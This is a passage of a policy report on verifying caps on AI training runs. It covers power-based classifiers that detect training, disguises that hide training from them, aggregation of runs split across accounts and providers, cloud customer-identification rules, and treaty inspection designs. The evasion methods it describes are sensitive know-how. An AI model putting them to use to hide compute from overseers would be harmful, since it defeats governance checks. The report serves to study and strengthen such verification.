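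They then made 680 recordings of disguised training. The classifier caught at least 99 percent of three unfamiliar kinds of disguise but only 48 to 88 percent of the fourth. Detection of the fourth rose to at least 98 percent when they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power while the program updates the model's parameters. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in the cases they measured.

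The inference in these recordings consisted only of models reading text, not writing answers. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, later tried two of the published classifiers on another model running on an H200. One labelled all of the model's prompt-reading as training. The other made this mistake only 2.4 percent of the time but completely missed one of the disguised training runs. High accuracy on one set of recordings evidently does not guarantee similar results on another customer's work.

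### Comparing the work with what the customer declared

Heim and colleagues suggested that providers ask large customers what they were running and check the answers. Kimpson tested a version of this idea that needs no examples of AI training. The system learns which power supply readings the declared work produces on a particular chip and raises an alarm when the readings differ.

Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip running a small language model. The system detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference on the test day, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and ran inference for less than half an hour, which is too little to show how often the system would falsely flag an honest customer.

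An alarm shows only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which could be a harmless new program. Cloud customers change their software often, and the provider would have to record each new kind of work before the system could recognise it. The provider would also have to make sure nobody was training a model during those recordings. Otherwise the system could learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm.

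A provider or inspector might also monitor the power draw of a whole data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this power draw and looked for the regular rhythm of a large training run. When the operator did not try to hide the run, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs within a five-minute period, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

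The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73 percent of those periods. Combining a full day of readings still exposed 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per day. In a small training experiment, this disguise also required 93 percent more computation to produce an equally good model. But the detection method has not yet been tested on measurements from a real data centre, where other machinery or software with a regular cycle could cause false alarms.

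### How many false alarms an error rate produces

A classifier that is right 98 percent of the time can still be wrong about most of the customers it flags. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 customers once each, and 10 of them are training a model. At the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the classifier would flag all or nearly all of the 10, along with about 30 of the other 990, so about three out of four alarms would be false. If the provider repeated the check every day for a month and the errors were random, it would get about 900 false alarms.

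The provider can reduce the number of false alarms by first ruling out customers whose bills are too small for a forbidden run. If that left 40 customers, including the 10 who were training, the provider could expect about one false alarm per round of checks. This works well only if the cap is high enough to leave few customers to check.

Taking several readings also helps, but only with random errors. If the readings were independent, the chance of three in a row being wrong would be about 0.003 percent. But a service that processes long documents may resemble training all day, and the classifier would then make the same mistake every time. The provider would have to ask that customer for an explanation or investigate in some other way.

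Even if a provider correctly detected training, that would not establish a violation, because most training would be legal under a cap. The provider would still have to find out whether the customer's chip-hours went into one model or several. Network traffic can help, since two groups of chips that never exchange data are unlikely to be training the same model at the same time. But if a single group of chips trains for two months, the traffic may not show whether it trained one large model or five smaller ones in succession.

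Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as developers find more powerful ways to adapt finished models, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Post-training often combines the two already, because the model writes many answers and is then trained on the best ones.

### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing protects a customer's code and data even from the company that owns the machine. It relies on a secure area within the processor, called a trusted execution environment, and the customer decides what information leaves it. Nvidia's H100 and data centre processors from AMD and Intel have this feature.

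Cloud providers already promise not to look at customers' data except to keep their systems running or comply with the law. Confidential computing could make it technically impossible for them to look. Heim and colleagues saw this as an advantage for customers who fear that a foreign government might force a provider to hand over their secrets. It would also prevent an investigator with a warrant from getting the code and training data through the provider, so the investigator would have to estimate total FLOP from chip-hours instead of from the model's design.

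The provider would still know how many chips the customer had rented and for how long, and could measure power and network traffic. It might lose access to the detailed readings from inside the chips. Heim and colleagues note that these readings can reveal something about a customer's data, so a manufacturer might decide to block them as well. A classifier like the one Rahman and Tajdari built would then stop working, but a probe on the power cables would not be affected.

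The same technology could give officials better information if customers cooperated. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips with built-in computation meters, and ways for customers to prove particular facts about their work without revealing code or data. A developer might, for example, prove that a training run used 8 × 10^23 FLOP. In 2024 Heim and colleagues considered such proofs promising but untested in commercial use. A proof from one provider's chips also would not show whether the developer had continued training the model elsewhere.

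### Adding up work from several accounts and providers

A provider's bill to a customer omits any part of a training run that the customer does elsewhere or under another name. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore advises inspectors to assume that a cloud company's apparently separate customers may all be working together.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for adding up the parts of a divided training run. Providers would verify their customers' identities and report to a central body any job that might be training, based on its total operations, speed and the bandwidth between its machines. To catch these parts, Seferis and Fist suggest that reporting start well below the legal limit, at 10^24 operations for a limit of 10^26.

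The central body would then add up a customer's jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a large amount of data. It would order an inspection if the total was above the limit, or if the customer was computing fast enough to reach the limit within about three years. The three-year cutoff is based on Seferis and Fist's assumption that a model that took longer would be out of date by the time it was finished.

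The paper's main argument is persuasive. A customer can disguise training by adding other activity but cannot remove the operations that training needs, so a disguise never makes the total smaller. But the paper does not test the method on real records, and the method deliberately accepts unnecessary inspections to miss as few training runs as possible.

The number of inspections this would cause depends on the limit. With a limit of 10^26 operations, the three-year rule would apply to customers with at least 2,700 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. With MIRI's cap of 10^24, it would apply to anyone with at least 27, which fit into four ordinary servers. It would then cover many ordinary businesses and universities, although it was meant for a handful of the largest developers.

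The method also depends on recognising the same customer at different providers. To protect privacy, Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report identification numbers instead of legal names, but that works only if a developer has the same number at every provider. Alibaba and Apex, for example, would have had different numbers unless someone had traced who owned Apex. The 2026 rule's ultimate-parent test would therefore be a better basis for matching customers than the 2024 proposal's list of individual owners. Neither approach would connect two independent companies that had agreed to train a model together, so officials would have to notice the data passing between them.

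Finally, every important provider would have to report to the central body. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the most advanced training. But ByteDance planned to use 36,000 Blackwell chips through Aolani, a small company that few outsiders would have thought to include. A lower cap would make more providers relevant, since many more companies can supply 1,000 chips than 36,000. Rules that add up the capacity of connected buildings, as the 2026 rule does for "linked data centers", help with a single operator but do not replace a shared record.

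### Training at several distant sites

A developer who trains a model across several sites has to keep the copies of the model synchronized. Seferis and Fist explain that in ordinary training, after every round of corrections, each site sends roughly as much data as the model contains. A model with 17 billion parameters takes up about 34 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. With one round per second, a site would have to send 272 gigabits per second, far more than an ordinary internet connection can carry.

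A 500-fold reduction, at the upper end of what newer methods often achieve, would bring this down to about 68 megabytes per second on average, or almost 6 terabytes a day. A provider that meters outgoing data could notice this, particularly if the data left at regular intervals. Seferis and Fist accept that their method would fail if sites could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, because there would be hardly any traffic to detect.

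The cited experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and involved models with up to about 1 billion parameters, trained at four sites with eight H100s each. INTELLECT-1, which Kryś and colleagues described in 2025, was ten times as large. Developers may well have gone beyond these results by the end of 2026.

A training run of 10^26 operations would still be far larger than any of these experiments, but MIRI's proposed cap is much closer to them. A developer could reach it by training a 17-billion-parameter model, less than twice the size of INTELLECT-1, for about a month on 200 H100s at each of five sites. If each site had a different provider, none of the five would have a particularly large customer.

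## Which training runs the rules would report: six examples

Whether officials would learn of a large training run depends mostly on who the developer is and whose machines it uses. Suppose governments have agreed to cap training runs at 10^26 operations, and six developers each break the cap with a run of 2 × 10^26. Each has the equivalent of 110,000 H100s in one data centre and trains with 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation. Each run takes about 53 days and passes the cap on day 27.

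These assumptions favour the 2024 proposal. The first is that the run exceeds both parts of the interim threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, total operations and cluster speed, so the threshold cannot be the reason a report is missing. The second is that the proposal had taken effect with that threshold, alongside the 2026 rule. The third is that customers who rent sign their contracts 30 days before training starts.

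A data centre with 110,000 H100s draws up to about 140 megawatts, enough for satellites to find it, but the pictures would not show whose model was training inside.

### A Norwegian start-up on an American cloud

Tarnvik, the fictional Oslo company, rents its chips from an American provider in Virginia. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would have to identify Tarnvik and report the run within 15 days of the contract, because the duty covers any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person". Officials would have the report at least 15 days before training started and about six weeks before the run passed the cap.

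The duty depends on which company signs the contract, not on where the chips are. If the chips were in Norway, the American provider would still have to report. If Tarnvik signed with the American company's Irish subsidiary, which would not count as a provider, there might be no report. Cloud companies often sell to European customers through European subsidiaries, so this could be a large gap.

The 2026 rule does not affect Tarnvik's rental, because neither Tarnvik nor its parent, if it has one, is based in an embargoed country.

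### A Chinese company using chips in the United States

A company headquartered in Chengdu rents the same machines in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would require the same report as for Tarnvik, since it treats all foreign countries alike. The report would also have to state where the training request came from. If the company rented through a subsidiary in Singapore but its engineers worked in Chengdu, that location might reveal the connection.

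The 2026 rule does not require the American provider to get a licence to rent out the chips, because they never leave the United States. The provider also does not have to report the training run, because the proposal is not in force. Other restrictions could still apply, for example if the provider knew that the model was for missile work.

### The same Chinese company renting in Malaysia

The Chengdu company now rents Nvidia chips from a Malaysian firm that owns its machines. The 2024 proposal would not require a report, because the provider is not a US person and is not reselling an American company's cloud service.

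The 2026 rule does apply. The 110,000 H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 1.74 billion, roughly 145 times the threshold. The exporter needs the licence if it knows about the Chengdu company when it ships the chips, and the data centre needs it if the company becomes a customer later. A data centre that was already renting to the company when the rule appeared has until 17 February 2027.

That transition period is longer than the training run, so an existing customer that started training on 19 November could finish around 11 January, more than a month before the data centre needed a licence.

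A licence application would describe the customer and the capacity it wanted. Officials would not necessarily learn that the chips were for a single run above the cap unless they asked.

### An American laboratory on an American cloud

An American laboratory rents the chips in Virginia. The cloud company would know it had an unusually large customer, but the 2024 proposal would exempt the account if the laboratory and all its beneficial owners were US persons. The 2026 rule would not apply either, because the chips stay in the United States and the customer is American.

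Foreign investment could change the first answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security would require providers to have procedures by which customers tell them about new beneficial owners. If an investor in Oslo acquired 25 percent of the laboratory, the provider would have to verify the investor's identity. A foreign chief executive living in San Francisco would make no difference, because anyone located in the United States counts as a US person.

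It is less clear whether the Oslo investor's stake would also make the training run reportable. The laboratory would still be an American company training its own model, which is hard to describe as a transaction by or for a foreign person. But the report form has a field for the name of the "foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner of the customer", which suggests the department expected some reports about American customers with foreign owners.

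### An American company in its own data centre

An American company trains the model on its own machines in the United States. The 2024 proposal defines cloud computing as a product or service offered to a consumer, so the company has no customer to identify. Google, for example, would have duties towards its foreign cloud customers but not towards its own AI laboratory.

The company would have to report the run if it were training the model for a foreign customer, but not if it were doing the same run on the same machines for itself.

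The 2026 rule also would not apply to an American company's data centre in the United States. The owner of a data centre abroad may need a licence to receive the chips, depending on the country. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, which include Saudi Arabia, and adds requirements for the five new countries. American companies in those five countries can be exempted by filing reports, but the reports cover hardware, so they would not reveal the run either.

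### A Chinese company on a Chinese cloud

The Chengdu company could instead rent Chinese chips from a Chinese provider in China. It would need about 145,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match the peak speed of 110,000 H100s. The 2024 proposal would not apply, because neither the provider nor the service is American.

American export law might still cover some of the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the 2026 rule keeps the worldwide scope of an older provision that controls certain foreign-made products because of the American technology behind them. But a Chinese cloud company renting to a Chinese customer is unlikely to apply for an American licence, and officials in Washington have little power to make it do so.

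The 2026 rule could have more effect on the supply of chips. It tightens the conditions for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for advanced chips. If the designer depended on a foreign foundry, the cluster might be harder to build. But officials would learn nothing from the rule about a training run on chips that already existed.

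### The six runs compared

The table assumes that the chips in the American examples are in the United States and that the last two of those examples involve no foreign beneficial owner.

| Training run | Who would know about the rental or run | 2024 proposal, had it taken effect | 2026 rule | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian start-up on a US cloud | The provider | Report | No licence | A US provider has a foreign customer |
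| Chinese company using chips in the US | The provider | Report | No licence | The customer is foreign, but nobody exports the chips |
| Chinese company renting in Malaysia | The provider, and possibly the chip exporter | No report | Licence | The provider is foreign, and the customer's headquarters are in China |
| US laboratory on a US cloud | The provider | No report | No licence | The customer and its owners are US persons |
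| US company in its own US data centre | The company | No report | No licence | Nobody is selling a cloud service |
| Chinese company on a Chinese cloud with Chinese chips | The Chinese provider | No report | No licence in practice | There is no US provider, and US officials have little power over the chips |

Only the Malaysian rental is subject to either duty today. It requires a licence for the capacity but no report of the run. If the 2024 proposal were also in force, officials would receive reports on two more of the six examples.

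### Who owns the chips that the largest developers use

The gaps matter more if they apply to the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American developers had at the end of 2025. The totals are in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same peak speed.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, best estimate | 90 percent range | Main source of chips |
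|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Owned by its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Owned by its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Owned by its parent |

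By these estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly everything they use, had about 48 percent of the five developers' combined computing power. The rented share could be somewhat different, because the estimates have wide ranges and Meta had also begun to rent from other companies. Still, the computing power of the largest American developers is split roughly evenly between chips rented from an American cloud and chips owned by the developer's parent company. The 2024 proposal would normally have missed training runs on either kind.

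When a developer rents chips, at least another company has a record of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models. The provider may know a lot about these customers. Amazon supplies Anthropic with Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that had about 470,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That is more than four times the size of the cluster in the six examples. A duty to report American customers' runs could use what Amazon knows, but it would not help with a run in Google's own data centres.

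A data centre can also change from one category to the other. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100 equivalents that xAI, now SpaceXAI, had built for its own models. Before the deal, no outside provider would have recorded a large run there. Now SpaceXAI is the provider, and because it trains competing models, it may learn much about its rival's activity without having to tell the government.

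Computing capacity only sets an upper limit on how much training a customer can do. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve users, and in 2024 it used more of its research computing for experiments than for final training runs. A provider that reported only its customers' total capacity would therefore reveal little about how many forbidden runs were taking place.

### How much capacity other developers could use

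The five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation worldwide, depending on how long companies take to install the chips they buy. Subtracting the five developers' share leaves roughly 6 to 10 million. The cluster in the six examples would be less than 2 percent of that remainder, so no one could enforce a cap by watching only those five developers.

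Not all of this capacity is available to rent. Some of it is used to recommend videos and products, generate images or run models that others have published. But the total is large enough that the rules for less prominent customers, including companies like Tarnvik, matter too.

The owners of AI chips are much easier to watch than the users. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the AI computing power it tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. **A reporting duty on these five American companies could cover most of the world's AI chips**, but only if it applied to their American customers, foreign subsidiaries and in-house laboratories. The 2024 proposal excluded all three in most cases.

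The American share could grow. In one illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue without enormous economic changes. But even a smaller shift towards these two companies would give customers whom the 2024 proposal exempted a larger share of the world's computing power.

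### Where the largest training runs probably take place

Ownership is only a rough guide to location, because American companies also run data centres abroad. But several of the largest known sites are in the United States. SpaceXAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis had about 550,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 90 percent of its total. Project Rainier in Indiana provided about 40 percent of Anthropic's total.

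These figures suggest that many of the largest American runs resemble the two examples in which an American developer uses chips at home, although they do not establish where either developer trained a particular model. The Malaysian example fits the Carnegie Endowment's finding that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly in Southeast Asia. The 2026 rule therefore covers an important part of Chinese training, but neither rule covers the best-documented American sites.

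The 2024 proposal would have been most useful for runs by foreign customers on American clouds. None of the five developers in the table is such a customer, and the two leading Chinese developers seem to have trained mainly elsewhere. The proposal might still have revealed a newcomer, or a Chinese company that moved its training to the United States after the 2026 rule made training in Malaysia harder.

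### The 2024 plan for American developers

The Commerce Department tried to cover domestic developers with a separate proposal in September 2024. Each quarter, a US company would have to report any cluster above the speed threshold and any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months, whether it rented its chips or owned them.

This would have covered the American laboratory on a rented cluster and the American company in its own data centre. Together with the customer reports and the 2026 rule, it would have left only the run on Chinese chips with neither a report nor a licence.

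Officials would usually have received notice before a run started, because developers plan large runs months ahead. But a company that already had the chips could decide on a 53-day run just after filing a quarterly notification and finish training before the next one was due. A cap would also need a duty to report such changes of plan immediately.

The department had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked Order 14110, which had called for it, so the quarterly notices never became mandatory.

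### The European Union's notification duty

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2025, the developer has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will.

The runs in the six examples would pass 10^25 operations on the third day. Even if the notice period started only then, the developer's notice would be due by about the 17th day, some ten days before the run passed the assumed cap of 10^26. In practice the deadline should come earlier because, according to the Act's preamble, developers reserve computing power in advance and can therefore know before training ends that a model will exceed the threshold.

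This duty can cover all six developers, because it applies to companies outside the EU that put their models on the European market. Even the Chengdu company, which uses Chinese chips, would have to notify the Commission if it planned to offer its model in Europe. The duty does not depend on the size of the cluster, the owner of the chips or the nationality of the customer.

The connection to the European market is also the duty's main weakness as a way to enforce a cap. The Act generally excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer that intended to keep its model for internal use, or to sell it only in China, could argue that it did not have to notify the Commission. A developer might also decide to enter the European market only after training, and the Commission would then learn about the model too late to prevent the run.

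### California's and New York's laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report about the model before or when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

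None of this requires a developer to announce a training run. The framework might describe how the company handles large runs in general, and a summary might mention a new model that its staff were already using. An official could not rely on either to learn about a run in progress. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but training a large model is not in itself an incident.

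Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, but not to give advance notice of each run. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. Both laws could help officials identify the companies capable of breaking a cap, and California's whistleblower protection might encourage an employee to reveal a dangerous project.

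These laws and the AI Act rely mainly on what developers disclose about themselves. If a developer rents a cluster, an investigator could compare its figure for total operations with the cloud company's billing records. If a developer trains in its own data centre, there are no outside billing records, so an investigator would need access to its internal records or to the machines.

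## Whether records gathered about a rival can serve an agreement with it

People with opposite plans for China support customer checks by cloud providers. Some want the United States to stay ahead in AI and would use the checks to keep Chinese companies off American chips. Others want Washington and Beijing to agree on a halt or a cap, and would use the checks to find forbidden training runs. Since both groups need providers to know their customers, the United States might build one system for export control now and adapt it to a treaty later.

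### Who wants the checks, and for what purpose

People who want to preserve an American lead mostly support the Remote Access Security Act. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, argues in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), that closing the cloud loophole requires a ban on access for foreign adversaries, know-your-customer duties for cloud providers, and clear enforcement powers. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an essay by a visiting fellow at CNAS in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the bill could not succeed without customer checks, because providers would need them to recognise the companies they had to refuse. It gives the example of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. Reuters journalists found this in Chinese procurement documents.

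Several plans for an international agreement call for similar checks. Scher and colleagues include oversight through cloud companies in the preparations for their treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would make customer checks a permanent part of a pause, and treats the Commerce Department's proposal as a precedent for a worldwide system. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a conditional treaty, discusses having providers report how much computing power developers use and cut off those who break the rules.

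| Proposal | Goal | Whom a provider would turn away |
|---|---|---|
| FDD Action | American lead | Customers from adversary countries |
| Issues in Science and Technology | American lead | "Entities of concern", mainly Chinese |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Conditional treaty | Developers who break its rules |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Worldwide pause | Anyone who wants a large amount of computing power without approval |
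| Scher and colleagues | Halt led by the United States and China | Anyone attempting forbidden training |

If an American company wanted to train the world's largest model, supporters of an American lead would want it to go ahead, while supporters of a halt would want the cloud provider to refuse. The two camps might also disagree about which customers to blacklist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests screening customers against sanctions lists such as the US Treasury's or the UN Security Council's. China can veto additions to the UN list, but it would probably not accept the Treasury's as the basis for a joint system, because that list includes Chinese companies.

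Successful export controls could make an agreement seem unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that if strong chip controls and cybersecurity preserved the American lead, Washington could regulate its own developers without fear of being overtaken, at least for a while. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. On that estimate, the American government needs China's cooperation to slow down safely. A longer lead would give Washington less reason to negotiate, although it might make China more interested in a cap that held back the leader.

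### What both purposes need

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for cloud providers in regulating AI: keeping models secure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules. Export controls and a cap would need much of the same staff and software. A compliance officer who can trace Apex to Alibaba could also trace two accounts to the same American laboratory, and a meter counts chip-hours the same way whatever the customer's nationality.

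The best argument for writing customer-identification rules before there is a treaty is how long the American scheme has taken. Nearly six years after Order 13984 called for customer identification, no such rule was in force. Governments that waited for a treaty could lose several years, during which better algorithms would keep reducing the computation needed to train a dangerous model.

Early records could also help negotiators find out what there is to monitor. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Only a minority contained specialised AI chips. The exact number was unknown, but Egan and Heim thought customer checks could help clarify it.

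Scher and colleagues sketch how two rivals might move from such records to a treaty. The United States and China would start by tracking chips at home and making limited declarations. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, capabilities and the hardware it runs on, but not its weights or algorithms. They would also notify each other before training runs above an agreed size. A government that already received its cloud providers' usage records could check its companies' figures before passing them on.

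But the two governments would have to count computation the same way. Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* proposes counting every computation that could have affected a model's output, even those used to prepare its training data. A cloud company's bill for AI chips would leave out data preparation done on ordinary processors or at another provider. If one country included this work and the other did not, both could report honestly and still accuse each other of cheating. Providers that had built their systems for the 2026 rule would also have to start recording chip-hours.

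### Records that leave out American companies

Both American schemes mostly spare American developers, so China would learn a lot from the records about its own companies and very little about Google or OpenAI. An export official can still use such records, because finding one barred customer is a success, but a treaty inspector needs a complete account. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a system in which a country demonstrates compliance by showing that permitted activities account for all its large-scale AI computing. If half the country's chips are missing from the records, the records can't show that those chips were used only for permitted activities.

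Supporters of shared use can reply that this is a legal choice, which lawmakers could change without rebuilding the system, because a provider that can measure a Norwegian customer's chip-hours can also measure an American customer's. Egan and Heim thought covering companies' in-house computing would probably require new legal authority, but they did not see it as a different kind of scheme.

That authority could be hard to get because much of the political support for the checks depends on their being aimed at foreigners. Many of the representatives who voted for the Remote Access Security Act might oppose a bill to monitor American laboratories as well, especially one meant to help enforce a limit on them.

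### Reports that go to one government

Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have reported training runs only to the Commerce Department. China would not have seen the reports and would have had good reason to regard them as intelligence gathering.

Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would pass everything it received or produced to both the United States and China, without filtering, so that each could reach its own conclusions. This solves the problem of one-sided records but may discourage governments from supplying information. For example, if an American intelligence agency told the technical body about a hidden data centre in China, China would receive the same report and might work out how the agency had found the site.

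Intelligence agencies usually protect information they share through originator control, which forbids a recipient to pass it on without the originating agency's permission. Scher and colleagues mention this as a possible model for protecting secrets, but it is hard to reconcile with their rule that the technical body withholds nothing from either country. The negotiators would probably need to separate routine declarations, which both governments could see in full, from intelligence tips.

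Declarations about computing would be sensitive too, since a rival could learn from them when an American laboratory was preparing a new model. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a comparable risk when they agreed in the START I treaty to share telemetry, the data that missiles transmit during test flights. Each side learned something about the other's weapons and gained evidence that the other side was keeping to the limits.

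### Whether confidentiality law allows sharing

American law protects information that companies give to export officials. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence applications and related information from the public unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. A data centre operator's application to rent chips to ByteDance would contain this kind of information. Finding a new use for such files would not by itself allow officials to give them to a treaty body.

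Congress could authorise the exchange, as it has done before for the Chemical Weapons Convention. American chemical companies send declarations about their plants to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. The government passes the required information to the treaty organisation in The Hague, whose inspectors visit some of the plants. A 1998 law protects the companies' secrets. China belongs to the convention, so the bureau already gathers company records for an agreement that includes a rival.

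A law that lets inspectors see company records works best if companies know from the start that this may happen. A company that applied for an export licence under a promise of confidentiality could object if the government later shared its application with China. To keep the option of a treaty open, lawmakers could write the rules now and have providers store the few figures a treaty would need, such as chip-hours and total operations, separately from names and payment details.

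A treaty body would also need its own safeguards for confidential information. Scher and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which must protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns during nuclear inspections and whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

### Evidence that a rival can check

China would have no reason to believe records supplied by the US Commerce Department, and the United States would be equally sceptical of China's. Either government could leave out a secret project, and a cloud company might help conceal it if the law required it to.

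Records can still be useful if inspectors treat them as claims to test. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of chip sales data instead of reading all of it. Inspectors could also sample cloud rental files and compare them with the machines in the building and the provider's power and network readings.

Sampling works much better against widespread cheating than against a single hidden run. Suppose a country declares 1,000 large rentals and inspectors examine the files on 100 of them, chosen at random. If ten of the 1,000 files are false, the inspectors have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, their chance is 10 percent. With a high cap, few rentals would be large enough to matter, and inspectors could examine all of them. A cap as low as 10^24 FLOP would give them far more files to examine.

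No sample of declared rentals would include an undeclared data centre. For suspected sites, the treaty would allow up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year in each country, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But each inspection would need the unanimous approval of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site. A refusal would arouse suspicion, but the other government still wouldn't know what was inside the building. Each country would still depend on satellites, informants and intelligence agencies to find what the other had not declared.

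### Denying access also removes records

Refusing to rent chips to Chinese companies may leave the American government knowing less about what they train. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* advised against restricting Chinese customers' cloud access under the export controls then in force, because this seemed infeasible and might do harm. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* noted that foreign services could often replace American ones, in which case it might be better to keep the ability to observe and influence customers.

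Chinese companies have found foreign cloud providers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and three co-signatories wrote in a February letter urging the Senate to pass the Remote Access Security Act that the Chinese technology company Tencent had obtained access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a cloud provider in Japan. That is about 50 times the capacity threshold in the 2026 rule. If each chip was as fast as those in a 72-chip rack, the cluster could exceed MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day at 40 percent utilisation.

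The signatories saw this example as evidence that the United States needed authority over remote access. But it also shows that a Chinese developer can obtain a great deal of computing power in an allied country without any American cloud company recording it.

The 2026 rule partly answers the objection, because it also applies to a Japanese provider that uses Nvidia chips. But a Chinese customer can still use smuggled or Chinese chips, and then neither the US government nor a treaty body would have a cloud provider to ask for records.

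Licences that allowed some rentals in return for usage reports would preserve more information than a general refusal. A treaty could offer the same bargain. In its draft agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes giving members access to shared, supervised computing power and denying it to non-members. A government would then get chips by accepting monitoring, whereas a Chinese company cannot be sure that any amount of openness would get it a licence under current American policy.

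### How bank checks became international standards

Egan and Heim propose an international body for computing modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The FATF has published 40 recommendations, including one that banks identify their customers, and each member writes them into its own law. The FATF cannot fine banks, but national regulators can. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* reports that the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for serious failures in its customer checks.

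The FATF relies on peer review to hold members to its standards. Officials from other countries examine a member's laws, visit its agencies and banks, and publish their ratings. The FATF also lists countries with serious weaknesses. It asks members to apply stricter checks to customers from the worst of them, and sometimes to take further measures. Separately, 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information about suspects through the Egmont Group.

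The system has been good at getting countries to pass laws. In a 2022 review, the task force found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012. Being put on the task force's "grey list" can be expensive, which gives governments a reason to comply. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that listed countries lost capital inflows worth 7.6 percent of GDP on average.

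It is much less clear how far these laws have reduced money laundering. The 2022 review found that many countries still struggled to act effectively on the risks they faced, and nobody knows how much money criminals launder. A body for cloud computing might likewise get dozens of countries to require customer checks long before anyone knew whether the checks exposed forbidden training.

Powerful members can also ignore criticism. In 2016 the task force gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies. It raised the rating in 2024, after Congress had created a register of company owners. A year later the Treasury largely abandoned the register. The task force could respond by lowering the rating again, but it could not make the United States restore the register.

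### Why a cap is harder than bank regulation

Governments mostly want to catch money launderers, who are usually private criminals, and few countries gain much strategic advantage from letting them use their banks. A training cap, by contrast, would restrain companies that governments regard as national champions, and perhaps military projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some countries may see a strategic advantage in breaking an agreement on AI.

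The FATF's main punishment would also be weaker against the countries that matter most. Egan and Heim suggest that the United States could ultimately enforce customer checks abroad by withholding chips, although they would rather rely on goodwill. That threat could work on Malaysia or Norway, but it could not make the United States itself comply, and it would have less effect on China as Chinese chips improved.

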